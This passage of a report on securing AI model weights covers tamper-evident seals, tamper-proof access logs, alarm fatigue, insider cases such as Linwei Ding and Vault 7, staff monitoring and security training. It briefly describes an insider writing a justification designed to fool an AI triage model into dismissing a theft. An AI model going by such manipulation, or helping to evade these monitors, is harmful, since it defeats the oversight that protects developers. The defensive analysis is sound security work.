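| Storage | Leaves spare seals in an open drawer | Anyone can take a new one to replace a seal they broke |
| Numbering | Treats the serial number as a stock code | Nobody can tell whether this is the seal that staff fitted |
| Fitting | Pulls it tight and leaves | The container may still open without disturbing the seal |
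| Inspection | Tugs at it to see whether it holds | A seal can hold firmly after someone has opened it and closed it again |
| Removal | Cuts it off to get at the contents | Nobody examines it, although some seals show tampering only as they come off |
| Disposal | Throws the pieces away | Nobody can re-examine it later, and a thief may reuse the parts |
| Reporting | Replaces a broken seal without telling anyone | The evidence of an entry is gone |

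In Princeton CITP's *Unpeeling the mystique of tamper-indicating seals*, the computer scientist Andrew Appel points out that most people see seals only on things they are forbidden to open, such as electricity meters. They never get to play with one, so they can't tell whether it is secure.

Johnston (2006), in *Some Comments on Choosing Seals & on PSA Label Seals*, argues that there is no best seal, because the choice depends on the adversary, the container, the staff and their training, among other things. Appel (2011), in *Security Seals on Voting Machines*, describes a tape that works well on a cardboard box but lifts easily from a steel cabinet. A developer that ships drives in plastic cases and also seals steel racks may therefore need two products, and inspectors will have to learn both.

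Seal numbers are useful only if someone compares them with a record that the thief can't change. If the sending site writes the seal number on a form that travels with the drive, a dishonest courier can replace the seal and the form together. The site should send the number separately. The receiving technician should type in the number she sees before the system shows her the expected one, so that the expected number doesn't influence her reading.

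Reporting also needs protection against abuse. Appel warns that someone could cut the seals on voting machines purely to cast doubt on an election. Similarly, a disgruntled employee could delay a training run by cutting the seals on a delivery of accelerators. A developer still has to treat each cut seal as a possible entry, so it should have a quick way to test or replace the equipment. Without one, managers will press staff to ignore broken seals.

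### What the Los Alamos team found

Johnston and Garcia's mid-1990s paper *Physical Security and Tamper-Indicating Devices* reported tests of 94 kinds of seal, 91 passive and three electronic. Most were widely used, some for critical applications. The team defeated all 94 with cheap, widely available tools. For each seal, they demonstrated one to three ways to get into the container without leaving evidence that the seal's normal inspection would detect. The 132 successful methods took an average of 4.3 minutes, ranging from three seconds to just over two hours.

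In a follow-up report, *Efficacy of Tamper Indicating Devices*, Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco (2002) tested 198 more seals and again defeated every one. They found that simple changes to a seal or its use could often make it much more effective, but that users almost never made those changes.

By 2006 the team had studied 244 seal designs in detail. One well-practised person working alone needed a median of 43 seconds to carry out the fastest attack on each seal. The team took a median of 12 minutes to think of the attack, although learning to do it well often took much longer. Price was a poor guide to quality, as each extra dollar spent on a seal added an average of 0.3 seconds to the time needed to defeat it.

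In the same study, Johnston and colleagues judged that 60% of the attacks had simple, inexpensive countermeasures, which more often involved changing how seals were fitted and inspected than changing the seals themselves. They judged that another 27% had feasible countermeasures that were harder or more expensive. A developer might therefore gain more by training its inspectors than by buying a more expensive seal.

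The 43 seconds is the time a practised attacker needs alone with the seal. It does not measure how likely a given thief is to succeed, because most thieves have not spent days practising on the same model of seal, and a rack may also be behind a guarded door and in view of a camera. But a technician whose escort leaves for coffee could have more than enough time.

All these figures come from one group of researchers, who chose the seals and carried out the attacks. Johnston and Garcia themselves acknowledge serious limitations in this kind of assessment. Still, Appel provides some independent support. He had no experience defeating seals, but he worked out how to defeat several products that New Jersey used or proposed for its voting machines.

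Weak seals can still be worth using. Johnston (1997), in *Real Deal on Seals*, notes that even an inexpensive, easily defeated seal can be a powerful psychological barrier for casual and novice adversaries. A seal on a rack may stop a curious contractor from opening it, but it is unlikely to stop a state that wants the weights.

### New Jersey's voting machines

New Jersey used seals for years without a working inspection procedure. Most of its counties had electronic voting machines that kept no paper record of each vote. A lawsuit challenged the machines' constitutionality because someone could change the count by replacing a machine's software. The state intended to rely mainly on seals for protection. Appel and Johnston both testified for the plaintiffs, so Appel's account is a participant's, though he supports much of it with documents and officials' testimony.

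When the polls closed, staff at each polling place were supposed to cut the seal on the cartridge that held the votes and write the seal's number on a form. Appel examined 50 of these forms from the February 2008 primary. Only half had a seal number in the right place. On the others, staff had left the space blank or entered the number of the voting machine. That November he and other observers watched five polling places close. Staff at about half of them did not know what to do with the seals, and at two they left the seals on the floor.

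Polling staff earned $200 for a 15-hour day, after two hours of training on how to run a polling place. Appel checked the manuals of three counties and found no explanation of what the seals were for or how to inspect them for tampering. Staff also had no list of the correct seal numbers. This could have been a good design, since they could not copy the numbers from a list, but somebody else had to compare the forms with the records. With half the numbers missing, Appel doubted that anyone took the comparison seriously. No county clerk refused to certify an election because of missing seal numbers.

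The state responded to criticism by changing the seals. It added three new kinds for the November 2008 election, replaced them all in December after an expert report showed how to defeat them, and announced another set in early 2009. By then it was proposing six kinds of seal in nine places on each machine. Johnston testified that he had never seen so many on one system, and that even high-security nuclear applications used at most three. He thought so many seals would reduce security, because inspectors could not give any of them enough attention.

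Some of the new seals were also hard to fit. The director of the state's Division of Elections ruined nine adhesive seals of one kind in a row during a demonstration. The two he then fitted had gaps that an inspector could have mistaken for tampering.

In February 2010 Judge Linda Feinberg ordered the state to write a seal-use protocol with a training curriculum and standard procedures for recording serial numbers. The state missed the July deadline, and by late September it still had not chosen the seals. After a problem in a June 2011 primary, the blog Freedom to Tinker reported that the state had not effectively implemented the security measures the court had ordered.

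New Jersey kept treating the problem as weak hardware, as someone who thinks of seals as locks would. But better procedures might not have been enough either. Appel thinks seals can work when the container was designed for them, they only have to work for a limited time, attackers have limited access, and people have good reasons to report anything odd. Voting machines met none of these conditions, because insiders and outsiders could reach them for years and some insiders had to open them to change the batteries.

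A drive that travels between two sites for a day or two could meet all of Appel's conditions. A rack that technicians open every month is more like a voting machine, because anyone repairing it has a reason to break the seal. Two-person integrity has to cover those visits.

Appel also asks whom a seal is supposed to reassure. In an election it is the public, but election officials fit and inspect the seals, and they may have an interest in the result. A developer that rents space from a cloud company has a similar problem if the company's technicians inspect the seals on the racks, because the developer is then relying on the people whose access the seals are meant to reveal.

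### Whether knowing the attacks helps inspectors

Johnston and colleagues argue that inspectors need to understand the vulnerabilities of the particular seal they use and look for the most likely attacks. They think this takes substantial training, many samples of attacked seals and considerable practice. If they are right, inspectors need to know what a tampered seal looks like, not just that someone may want to steal the weights.

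The argument is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. In the study of 94 seals, Johnston and Garcia wrote only that they "believe" awareness of likely attacks would dramatically improve detection. The tests measured how quickly an attacker could work and did not compare trained inspectors with untrained ones.

In a more relevant test, at a seals conference in 2006, 71 tamper-detection experts tried to identify tampering that a college student on Johnston's team had done to consumer packaging, using only simple methods. According to Johnston and Warner, the results were statistically the same as random guessing. This suggests that general expertise may not help much with an unfamiliar product, but the test had no comparison group that had practised on samples. It also used packaging rather than the seals on a rack or shipping case, and it was small enough that it could have missed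 a modest level of skill.

At the New Jersey trial, Appel gave the judge two padlock-shaped seals and told her that he had tampered with one, but not how. She examined both and said, "For the record, I can't see any difference." In her written opinion, after she had learned what he did, she described the marks as visible, "albeit subtle". She knew exactly why the seal mattered and that one of the two was bad, but she still could not tell which until she knew what to look for. This is an anecdote about one person looking at two seals.

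A developer could run a better test with its own seals. It could tell two groups of inspectors why the seals matter, but let only one group handle attacked samples. Both groups would examine the same mixture of intact and tampered seals. The developer would need to count both the tampered seals each group caught and the intact ones it rejected, since an inspector who rejected every seal would also catch all the tampered ones.

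Such training could also teach a dishonest inspector how to attack a seal, so the developer should show inspectors the marks an attack leaves but not how to carry one out.

### How many seals to inspect

An inspection's value depends on how many seals people examine and how often they recognize one that has been tampered with. As an illustration, suppose a company has 200 seals, a thief has tampered with two, and an inspector examines 50 chosen at random.

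The chance that the 50 include neither bad seal is 150/200 × 149/199, or about 56%. The chance that they include both is 50/200 × 49/199, or about 6%. That leaves about 38% for exactly one. If the inspector recognizes 10% of the tampered seals she examines, her chance of catching at least one is:

1 − (0.56 + 0.38 × 0.9 + 0.06 × 0.9²) ≈ 5%

The same calculation gives the other results:

| Share of tampered seals the inspector recognizes | Chance of catching at least one if she examines 50 | Chance if she examines all 200 |
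|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 19% |
| 80% | 36% | 96% |
| 100% | 44% | 100% |

An inspector who is poor at recognizing tampering and examines all 200 seals is less likely to catch the thief than a good inspector who examines 50. If a careful inspection takes four times as long as a quick look, both inspectors spend the same amount of time. A manager who counts only completed inspections would prefer the first inspector.

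The 19% is also optimistic because the two checks can fail together, as with two approvers who had the same training. If both seals show the same sign of tampering and only 10% of inspectors know that sign, the chance of detecting it is 10% even when they examine every seal.

The choice of seals also has to be random, or insiders will learn which ones nobody checks.

Better recognition of tampering also makes an inspector's reports more credible. Suppose a thief has tampered with two of 200 seals, and the inspector examines them all and wrongly questions 1% of the intact ones, or about two per round. If she recognizes 10% of tampered seals, she would find an average of 0.2 per round, so about ten of every 11 reports would be false. If she recognizes 80%, she would find an average of 1.6, and almost half her reports would be correct. In rounds without a thief, every report would be false.

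### Sending the seal to the experts

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, has long avoided some of these problems by having specialists examine its seals. Since the 1960s it has used a coin-sized copper and brass seal, with a wire that runs through it and around the container. Before an inspector attaches the seal, the agency marks its inside surfaces and records the pattern.

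Months or years later, an inspector checks the wire and the container for damage, cuts the wire, and takes the seal back to IAEA headquarters in Vienna, where staff compare its markings with the record. The agency verified more than 17,000 passive seals in 2021, according to its article *Small device big effect*.

The field inspector still has to notice whether someone has bypassed the seal by damaging the container, but she can leave recognizing a good counterfeit to the experts in Vienna, who can specialize in it. The person who brings back the seal can't change their records. This doesn't guarantee success, since Johnston's team reports defeating seals used in nuclear applications too.

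Laboratory checks are slow and expensive, so the IAEA has developed a replacement seal that inspectors can verify on site with a special reader. The IAEA quotes one of its experts as saying that the reader makes tampering "immediately obvious". *IAEA Safeguards* describes a fibre-optic seal called COBRA, which the agency has also used for some years. Closing the seal cuts some fibres at random, which creates a unique pattern of light. A camera records the pattern when an inspector fits the seal, and someone compares that image with a new one at the next inspection.

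*Puck Passive Loop Seal* (White, Parada and colleagues, 2024) describes a seal from Sandia National Laboratories that an untrained guard could check. It is a transparent disc filled with coloured beads that turn black when air gets in. But of 83 prototypes built for testing, five changed colour accidentally before the tests began. Later prototypes with openings for a wire darkened enough within three to four months that someone could mistake the change for tampering.

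White and colleagues also recommend replacing seals regularly, because a seal that stays in place for years gives an adversary more time to plan. For a similar reason, they recommend eventually retiring whole seal designs. This advice applies to a developer's backup drives, which may stay in storage far longer than other drives spend in transit.

*Developing reliable safeguards seals for application verification and removal by State operators* (2017) considers a planned Swedish repository for spent nuclear fuel, where someone would have to fit and remove seals almost daily for decades. It examines seals that the repository's own operators could handle, because sending IAEA inspectors each time would be too great a burden. When cloud technicians handle their hardware, AI developers face much the same choice between sending an inspector and letting the technicians handle the seals.

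For shipments of weights, a developer could copy the older IAEA system on a small scale. The sending site would photograph each seal and send the picture directly to a few trained examiners. A technician at the receiving site would photograph the seal and the case from every side, remove the seal as instructed, and give it to the examiners. Nobody would connect the drive until the examiners had approved the seal. The technician could do this without knowing how a thief might attack the seal, but she would need to know that if it is missing or damaged, the drive stays disconnected, even if a team is waiting for it.

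## Keeping and reading access logs and alarms

A broken seal is evidence that someone opened a rack, but it usually doesn't show who opened it or what they did inside. An access log can show both if the thief couldn't change it and somebody reads it.

### What makes a log useful

Each log entry has to identify one person. If five engineers share an administrator's password, the log shows only that "admin" copied the weights, and each of the five can blame the others. Automated programs cause the same problem when they run under their own accounts, so the log has to include the engineer who started the program as well as the program itself.

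The people a log covers must not be able to alter it. Administrators can often edit files on the machines they run, so each machine should immediately send its log entries to a separate system run by different administrators who have no access to the weights. Stealing the weights and erasing the evidence would then normally take two people.

Someone also has to read the log. Assigning the job to "the security team" is too vague. A developer should be able to name who is reading it today and who takes over when that person is on holiday. The reader needs rules for how far back to search after a suspicious entry, whose access to suspend, and whom to call. If suspending an account requires approval from the account holder's manager, a thief may have hours to finish the theft.

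### How chained hashes expose a deletion

A hash function turns any text into a short code. The same text always produces the same code, and changing the text almost certainly changes the code. In a chained log, the system calculates each entry's code from that entry and the previous entry's code, so each code also depends on all earlier entries.

A toy version shows how this works. Suppose the rule is to multiply the previous code by 10, add the new entry, and keep the remainder after dividing by 97. The chain starts at 0, and the entries are 12, 45 and 7:

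- The first code is 0 × 10 + 12 = 12.
- The second is 12 × 10 + 45 = 165, which leaves 68.
- The third is 68 × 10 + 7 = 687, which leaves 8.

If a thief deletes the second entry, anyone who recalculates the chain gets 12 × 10 + 7 = 127, which leaves a remainder of 30 instead of 8.

A thief who controls the whole log could replace its final code, 8, with 30. The system should therefore regularly send its latest code to a machine he can't reach. If that machine has stored the 8, the 30 in the altered log won't match it.

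This toy rule is easy to cheat. He could replace the last two entries with a single entry, 82, because 12 × 10 + 82 = 202, which also leaves 8. With real hash functions, such as SHA-256, finding a substitute like this is practically impossible.

Even with chaining, if the system sends out its code every ten minutes, a thief can delete entries made since the last code without being detected. Chaining also can't reveal activity that the system never logged because someone had switched logging off. Each machine should therefore send a routine entry every minute, even when nothing has happened, so that a missing entry triggers an alarm. Somebody or something also has to compare the codes.

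### The CIA's missing records

In March 2017 WikiLeaks began publishing CIA hacking tools under the name Vault 7. The CIA's WikiLeaks Task Force finished an internal review that October, and Senator Ron Wyden released a redacted version in 2020. The review found that users had shared administrator passwords and that the agency had no effective controls on removable media. The agency did not monitor what users did on the system that held the tools, and it kept no robust record of activity on the system's servers. The CIA learned of the theft about a year after it happened, when WikiLeaks announced it. The review acknowledged that if the thief had given the tools to a foreign state instead, the agency might still not have known.

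The task force estimated the loss at between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes. Such a wide range suggests that investigators could learn little from the surviving records. In 2022 a jury convicted Joshua Schulte, a former CIA programmer, of the theft. Prosecutors said he had deleted log files to hide it.

The staff who shared those passwords built tools for breaking into other people's computers, so they must have known what a thief could do with a password. Explaining the threat would have taught them little. The review blamed the unit's priorities, which put building tools ahead of securing its own systems.

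### What the reader needs to know about weights

Someone new to a log of weight accesses would probably worry about the wrong entries. A server that runs a model may read the complete weights every time it starts, including at three in the morning. A training run saves enormous files on a schedule. The entries that matter may look much duller:

| Entry | Likely innocent if | Worth investigating if |
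|---|---|---|
| A server reads all the weights at night | It was due to restart | It never starts serving the model |
| A training run saves a copy to another site | The schedule lists the save | A second copy goes somewhere else |
| An engineer reads one of the files that make up the weights | An approved task needs that file | He reads a different file each day until he has them all |
| An approved export finishes | Its size matches the request | Much more data left than the request covered |
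| A machine stops logging for six minutes | Engineers were updating it | Someone used the weights just before or after |

To tell these apart, the log reader needs the schedule of saves, the machine inventory and a current list of who works on what. She also needs to look at months of activity, because an engineer who collects one file a day won't look unusual on any single day.

### Linwei Ding's uploads

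Google logged an insider's thefts but did not discover them for about 19 months. Linwei Ding joined the company in 2019 as a software engineer working on its AI data centres. According to the original indictment, *United States of America v. Linwei Ding* (U.S. Department of Justice, 2024), he copied text from internal documents into the Notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDF files and uploaded them to a personal Google account. The uploads began on 21 May 2022 and continued until spring 2023.

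The indictment cited more than 500 files. The government later put the total at 1,255 documents, or about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News Service's *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer's AI secrets case*.

The files contained trade secrets about Google's chips, the software that links thousands of them for training, and a custom network card, rather than model weights. The U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, lists these secrets in its announcement of the January 2026 verdict, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage And Theft Of Confidential AI Technology*. Fourteen thousand pages take up far less space than the weights of a frontier model, so they are easier to hide in ordinary traffic.

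Security staff explained at the trial why they had missed the uploads. Google's software for tracking uploads and downloads recorded six million events a day, according to the news magazine The Wire China. An automated tool was supposed to flag suspicious ones, but it relied on details such as a document's author and folder, which Ding's copying and pasting had removed. His lawyers said that more than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of the documents, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). If so, a log entry showing that he had opened one would have been very weak evidence of wrongdoing.

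Google had a good chance to catch Ding in December 2023, when it noticed he had uploaded another 66 files. An investigator called him on 8 December. Ding said he wanted evidence of his work and was not planning to leave. He signed a statement that he had deleted all the company's non-public information, and the investigator closed the case. The earlier uploads were in Google's records, but the company did not find them until it searched his activity history three weeks later.

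Ding also learned from the call that Google had noticed. Six days later he booked a one-way ticket to Beijing. According to the trial evidence, he downloaded the stolen files to his own computer less than two weeks before resigning on 26 December, so the download came after he signed the statement.

On about 29 December Google learned from an outside tip that he had presented himself as the chief executive of his own company at an investor conference in Beijing. It cut off his access, searched his history and found the uploads. *When Trusted Access Becomes A Threat* (McConnell, 2026), a law firm article, treats the case as an example of a company that spotted suspicious activity and reported it promptly. Google did report him promptly once it knew, but when it had detected suspicious activity itself earlier, it had closed the matter after he signed a promise.

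The outcome might have been different if a rule had required the investigator to search at least two years of an employee's uploads before contacting that employee about an upload. The investigator could have followed this rule without suspecting espionage or understanding the chips.

### The badge that stayed in California

The indictment also alleges that Ding had a colleague scan his badge while he was in China. Law360's *Ex-Google Software Engineer Stole AI Secrets, Feds Say* gives the dates as 4, 6 and 8 December. The badge record for 8 December showed Ding at work in California. The investigator called him that day, when it was 1 a.m. where Ding was, and testified that the room was very dark and that he didn't think Ding was in the office.

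Google had a control that, according to the indictment, should raise an alert when an employee's badge and network address place him in different locations. The Wire China reports that Google failed to flag the mismatch.

The colleague, an intern, testified that Ding hadn't told her he was going to China to raise money for his company. She also said it was not uncommon for staff to swipe badges for one another after Google introduced a return-to-office policy in 2023. She may therefore have seen the badge record as an attendance check and the swipe as a small favour. A developer that uses one record for both attendance and security gives honest employees a reason to falsify it. It could use a different record for attendance, or at least explain that the badge record also shows who was in the building when something went missing.

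Prosecutors did not prove everything they alleged:

| Claim | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Ding stole trade secrets | The jury convicted him on seven counts, and the judge let them stand |
| He did so to benefit the Chinese government | The jury convicted him on seven counts, but the judge overturned them for lack of evidence |
| A colleague scanned his badge | The intern testified about it, but it was not one of the charges |
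| He passed the files to someone else | Prosecutors offered no evidence of this |

In September the judge sentenced Ding to just under a year in prison, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

### The guards at Y-12

On 28 July 2012 three protesters cut through three fences at the Y-12 plant and reached the building that stores its highly enriched uranium. *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012), by the US Department of Energy's Office of Inspector General, describes how guards responded to the alarms. One guard silenced an alarm without looking out of the gun port or window. Another checked with a movable camera but didn't notice the protesters in the picture. A fixed camera covering that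 spot had been broken for about six months. When the protesters beat on the outside wall with a hammer, guards assumed they were maintenance workers.

The guards at Y-12 were used to false alarms. The site was installing a new alarm system called Argus but kept using old sensors with it, and the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Security Improvements at the Y-12 National Security Complex* (2015) found that this had significantly increased false and nuisance alarms. Accounts of the break-in often say the increase was tenfold. Oak Ridge Today reported that members of Congress heard that animals had set off many of the alarms and that this might have "numbed" the guards.

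The guards probably understood the threat, since they were protecting one of the country's main stores of bomb material. But nearly all the alarms were false, so they had good reason to think that any given one was. That doesn't excuse the guard who silenced an alarm without looking out of the window, which would have taken a few seconds. Where a camera was broken, though, checking an alarm properly meant sending someone out, and the cause was often an animal. Few people would keep doing that promptly for months.

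Managers had more power to fix this than the guards did. They had classed the cameras as less than critical, which allowed repairs to wait. Staff tested only whether equipment produced a signal. Federal and contractor officials received a daily report of faulty equipment, but they never worked out whether the faults together left part of the site unprotected. The plant had also moved maintenance workers onto installing Argus, which increased the repair backlog, according to ExchangeMonitor's *HSS Report Reveals Details About Y-12 Security Breach* (2014). Within 24 hours of the break-in, the plant reclassified the cameras as critical.

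In *Guard Scapegoated in the Y-12 Security Debacle*, the campaign group POGO called the guard who first responded a scapegoat and asked who had known about the broken cameras. The criticism is fair as far as the alarms go, but it is harder to apply to what the guard did on arrival. He stayed in his vehicle on the phone, didn't notice the protesters until they walked up to surrender, and then let them take things out of their backpacks.

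### One theft among thousands of flags

Most of the alarms that a developer's log reviewers see can be false. Suppose staff and programs access the weights 10,000 times a week, and a monitoring system wrongly flags 1% of the honest accesses. That makes 100 false flags a week, or 5,200 a year. If there is also one attempted theft a year, and the system has a 90% chance of flagging it, only about one flag in 5,800 is real.

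Investigating the false flags at 15 minutes each takes 1,300 hours a year, which is most of one person's job. After three years, that person will have investigated more than 15,000 of them and may never have seen a real threat. She will have learned to close flags quickly because doing so is almost always correct.

Because thefts are so rare, false flags would far outnumber real ones even at a low error rate. If a system wrongly flags 1% of honest accesses, its supplier can honestly advertise it as 99% accurate on them, but it would raise 5,200 false flags a year for the one attempted theft. Even at 0.1%, there would be 520.

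These figures assume a theft involves a single access. A thief who takes the weights in 20 pieces gives the system 20 chances to flag him, which helps if someone connects the flags. If a different reader reviews each flag, all 20 may look like honest mistakes.

### Reducing the number of flags

The simplest remedy is to have people judge fewer accesses. If approved programs make 9,000 of the 10,000 weekly accesses, software can check those against the schedule and report only departures from it. If a reader then handles only flags on the 1,000 accesses by people, the same 1% false-flag rate produces ten false flags a week instead of 100.

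A developer can also require two warning signs before it flags an access. Suppose an unusual location and an unusual amount of data each appear in 1% of honest accesses, independently of each other. Both then appear in only 0.01%, or about one access a week. But if each sign appears in 90% of thefts, again independently, both appear in 81%, so the system misses 19% of thefts instead of 10%. A thief who knows the rule also needs to avoid only one of the signs. Ding tried to avoid one with the borrowed badge.

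Automatically closing flags that match an approved request is riskier. It saves a lot of work, but it hides every theft in which the thief lied to get approval.

Automated triage uses software, increasingly an AI model, to investigate flags first and pass on only the suspicious ones. Suppose it dismisses 95% of the false flags and keeps 90% of the real ones. The reader then gets five false flags a week instead of 100. Suppose also that she recognizes a theft 20% of the time when she has to rush and 80% of the time when she doesn't:

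| | Theft flagged | Flag survives triage | Reader recognizes it | Overall chance of a catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without triage | 90% | – | 20% | 18% |
| With triage | 90% | 90% | 80% | 65% |

Triage loses one real flag in ten, but it more than triples the chance of catching a real one because the reader has time to think. The whole benefit depends on her using that time, so if the company fills it with other work, the catch rate could fall below 18%.

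Most evidence on the accuracy of automated triage comes from tests. In a 2025 study by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, analysts who used an AI assistant investigated alerts faster and more accurately than those who didn't. A company that sells such an assistant sponsored the study. ExCyTIn-Bench, released in 2025 by Microsoft researchers and academic colleagues, tests AI models on questions about the logs of simulated attacks. The best model at the time earned about 37% of the available credit. Models have improved greatly since then, so that score is a poor guide to what they can do now.

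A more lasting weakness of both tests is that they don't cover employees stealing files they are allowed to open. Testimony at Ding's trial in January 2026 described a real insider whom the automated tool missed. That was one tool with a specific blind spot, and a model that read the text of his PDFs might have recognized their contents. Still, accuracy against outside hackers may not carry over to employees.

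An engineer who wants to steal weights can write a justification designed to get the AI triage model to treat his request as harmless, so the model should check his claims against other records, as a human approver should. Someone should also read a random sample of the flags the model dismisses to learn which thefts it tends to miss.

### Objections to monitoring staff

The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues would increase monitoring with an employee's sensitivity level, from periodic checks at the lowest level to intensive monitoring of restricted-system use at the highest. Employees have several reasons to dislike this monitoring.

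Monitoring can invade employees' privacy, since records of uploads, locations and working hours can reveal an illness, a job search or a plan to form a union. A developer can avoid much of this by monitoring the systems that hold the weights instead of everything its employees do. It can also delete old records on a schedule and log every search that a security officer makes. But narrow monitoring can miss signs of theft. Linwei Ding, who stole AI trade secrets from Google, used a work laptop, a personal account and a borrowed badge, and a company that watched only its most sensitive servers would have missed all three. Narrow monitoring is easier to justify for weights, because a developer can keep them on a few systems.

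Monitoring can also treat some employees unfairly. If travel to China raises a flag, many of the false flags will fall on people visiting their parents. The Wire China notes that an earlier American campaign against Chinese espionage led to mostly failed prosecutions of academics of Chinese origin. A developer should flag what people do with the weights and apply the same thresholds to everyone. It should also check whether some groups get more false flags than others, because with 5,200 false flags a year, a small bias would affect a lot of innocent people. When someone is flagged, the developer should quietly check the records before making an accusation.

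Some employees will object that monitoring shows distrust and makes people less trustworthy. Chase Thiel and colleagues found some evidence for the second claim in *Stripped of Agency*. Monitored employees were more likely to break rules, apparently because they felt less responsible for their own behaviour. The effect was weaker when they thought their employer treated them fairly. The research covered ordinary workplaces and minor misconduct, so it is weak evidence about whether monitoring would make anyone steal model weights. Staff who resent monitoring may still be less willing to report a colleague who worries them.

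Monitoring staff secretly would make them resent it more and may be illegal. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights ruled for a man whose employer had read his messages, partly because the Romanian courts had not established whether the company had warned him about the monitoring in advance. An employer can warn staff without revealing what triggers an alarm. Staff who know what the badge record is for may also be less willing to use a colleague's badge.

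A whistleblower who thinks a model is dangerous may need to gather documents and talk to a regulator, and the developer could use its logs to identify them. The developer can reduce this risk by keeping weight logs separate from records of what people read and write, and by letting an outside body receive complaints through a channel the security team can't see. Employees would still have to trust the developer not to combine the records, which is a good reason to require a second person, from outside the security team, to approve any search for a named employee.

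Good logs can also protect staff. If administrators share a password and the weights are stolen, all of them are suspects and none can easily prove their innocence. If each has a separate account and nobody can alter the log, most can clear their names the same day.

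## Explaining the threat: training and security culture

A log reader can have complete records and plenty of time and still not know what a theft would look like. The same goes for an approver or a technician. Training is how a developer tells them, and the content should differ by role because each of them sees a different part of a theft:

| Role | The reason to give | What to practise | What the person can do without |
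|---|---|---|---|
| Approver | A colleague may be stealing or acting under threat, and nobody can recall a copy | Telling real requests from invented bad ones, including one from a senior engineer | Which transfers set off an alarm |
| Seal inspector | A thief may open a case and close it so that it looks untouched | Handling attacked samples of the seals in use | How to carry out the attacks |
| Log reader | A thief will try to look like a scheduled job | Finding a theft that a trainer has planted in old logs | Permission to read the weights |
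| Data-centre technician | Some drives hold files that a thief needs only to copy | Stopping work when a serial number is wrong or an escort leaves | Which rack holds which model |

A technician who handles drives may work for another company and never see a model. A supervisor could still brief him in a minute or two, without explaining how models work. The supervisor would tell him that some drives in the room hold files that would be dangerous if stolen, so a thief might ask him to plug in a device "for testing" or to record a drive as destroyed when it isn't. If that happens, he should stop and call a particular number, and nobody will blame him for a false alarm.

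The IAEA's *Self-assessment of Nuclear Security Culture in Facilities and Activities* (2017) sets a similar standard for nuclear sites. One sign of a healthy organization is that all staff and contractors know why they have security duties and how those duties fit into the broader picture. Including contractors matters for AI developers that rent space from cloud companies.

Telling people what the drives are worth could also tempt them. Camp and Williams found that some nuclear insiders stole for very modest reasons. Leonid Smirnov wanted a new stove and refrigerator, and another man hoped to take his girlfriend out to dinner. A developer can reduce this risk by describing the harm a stolen copy could do without mentioning the price.

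### Explaining a step without describing the defences

Security organizations usually limit what any one insider can learn by following the need-to-know principle, which gives people only the information their work requires. But at Oak Ridge, this principle also kept staff from recognizing a danger in their own plant.

One way to apply the principle is to ask whether a fact would help someone steal the weights unnoticed. For example, all engineers can know why there is an egress limit (a cap on how fast data can leave), because a thief could guess the reason anyway. The engineers who run the network also need to know the exact limit. Only the few people who maintain the alarms need to know which pattern of small transfers would trigger one.

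Deciding who should learn which warning signs is harder, because people who know the signs could use that knowledge to avoid detection. For example, an approver who knows what makes a request look suspicious can write a malicious one that looks normal. A developer can limit this risk by teaching each person only the signs relevant to their own task. The approver then has no special knowledge of seals, and the seal inspector can't approve an export. But nobody may connect an odd request with a damaged seal found a few days later, so at least one small team has to receive reports about both.

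A company that doesn't want to reveal its own weak points can teach with failures from elsewhere. For example, trainers can use the story of John Walker's key lists to explain briefly why an intact file doesn't prove that nobody has copied it. Bunn and Sagan observed in 2014 that nuclear plants routinely shared lessons from accidents but had no comparable system for security incidents. AI developers would need such a system for their staff to learn from thefts at other companies.

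### What the laboratories tell their staff

OpenAI's training relies on stories. In one, a spy keeps turning up at a playground with a child and asks about the employee's work. In another, a foreign intelligence operation tries to seduce an American diplomat in Russia by sending a blonde woman to his hotel room with champagne. When he declines, it sends a redheaded woman, and then a young man. According to Mint, the company also tells staff not to wear its logo outside the office and to use privacy screens on public transport, and it reminds them often, including on Slack. Press reports give less detail about the similar warnings at Anthropic and Google.

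Stories like these probably make the threat easier to believe. They also show how an approach can begin long before anyone asks for a secret, which is useful to someone who might otherwise become an unwitting insider or a target for blackmail.

But none of the reported scenarios involve a fellow engineer as the spy. The closest is the warning about whiteboards, which concerns kitchen and cleaning staff. An engineer could follow all of this advice and still approve a teammate's request for the weights without reading it. The companies may cover that elsewhere in their training, since press reports describe only parts of it. The reports also concern only the companies' own employees, so they don't show what anyone tells a cloud company's technicians or guards.

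### Warnings that competed with speed

Staff judge how serious a threat is partly by what their managers do about it. In November 2026, Reuters reported (via NDTV) that some OpenAI staff began raising security concerns before ChatGPT launched in late 2022. Five people familiar with the matter said that employees took these concerns to top leaders and the board, and that some concluded management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic. Will DePue, a researcher who resigned in April 2026, wrote publicly that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security."

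One complaint was that OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, so anyone with access could see details of sensitive projects unrelated to their work. Another was that employees often modified internal tools, such as the isolated environments for testing new models, and did not always check the changes for security problems. In 2023 a researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, wrote an internal memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab" and shared it with some board members after an outsider had hacked into the company. OpenAI said that the hacker reached only Slack channels open to all staff.

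OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security and that its recent actions show the programme "doing its job". It said that it now reviews its internal tools regularly, that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the shared repository does not contain the model weights. One of Reuters' sources said that in August an executive reassigned a quarter of the company's production engineers to security infrastructure.

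Most of the critics are anonymous, and much of what they describe is in the past. Their complaints are about code and research documents, so they don't show that the weights were poorly protected. The August reassignment could mean that the critics were right, or that the company had started listening. Either way, an employee who reports a weakness and sees nothing change for years has little reason to report the next one, even after vivid training.

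### Belief in the threat as the base of a culture

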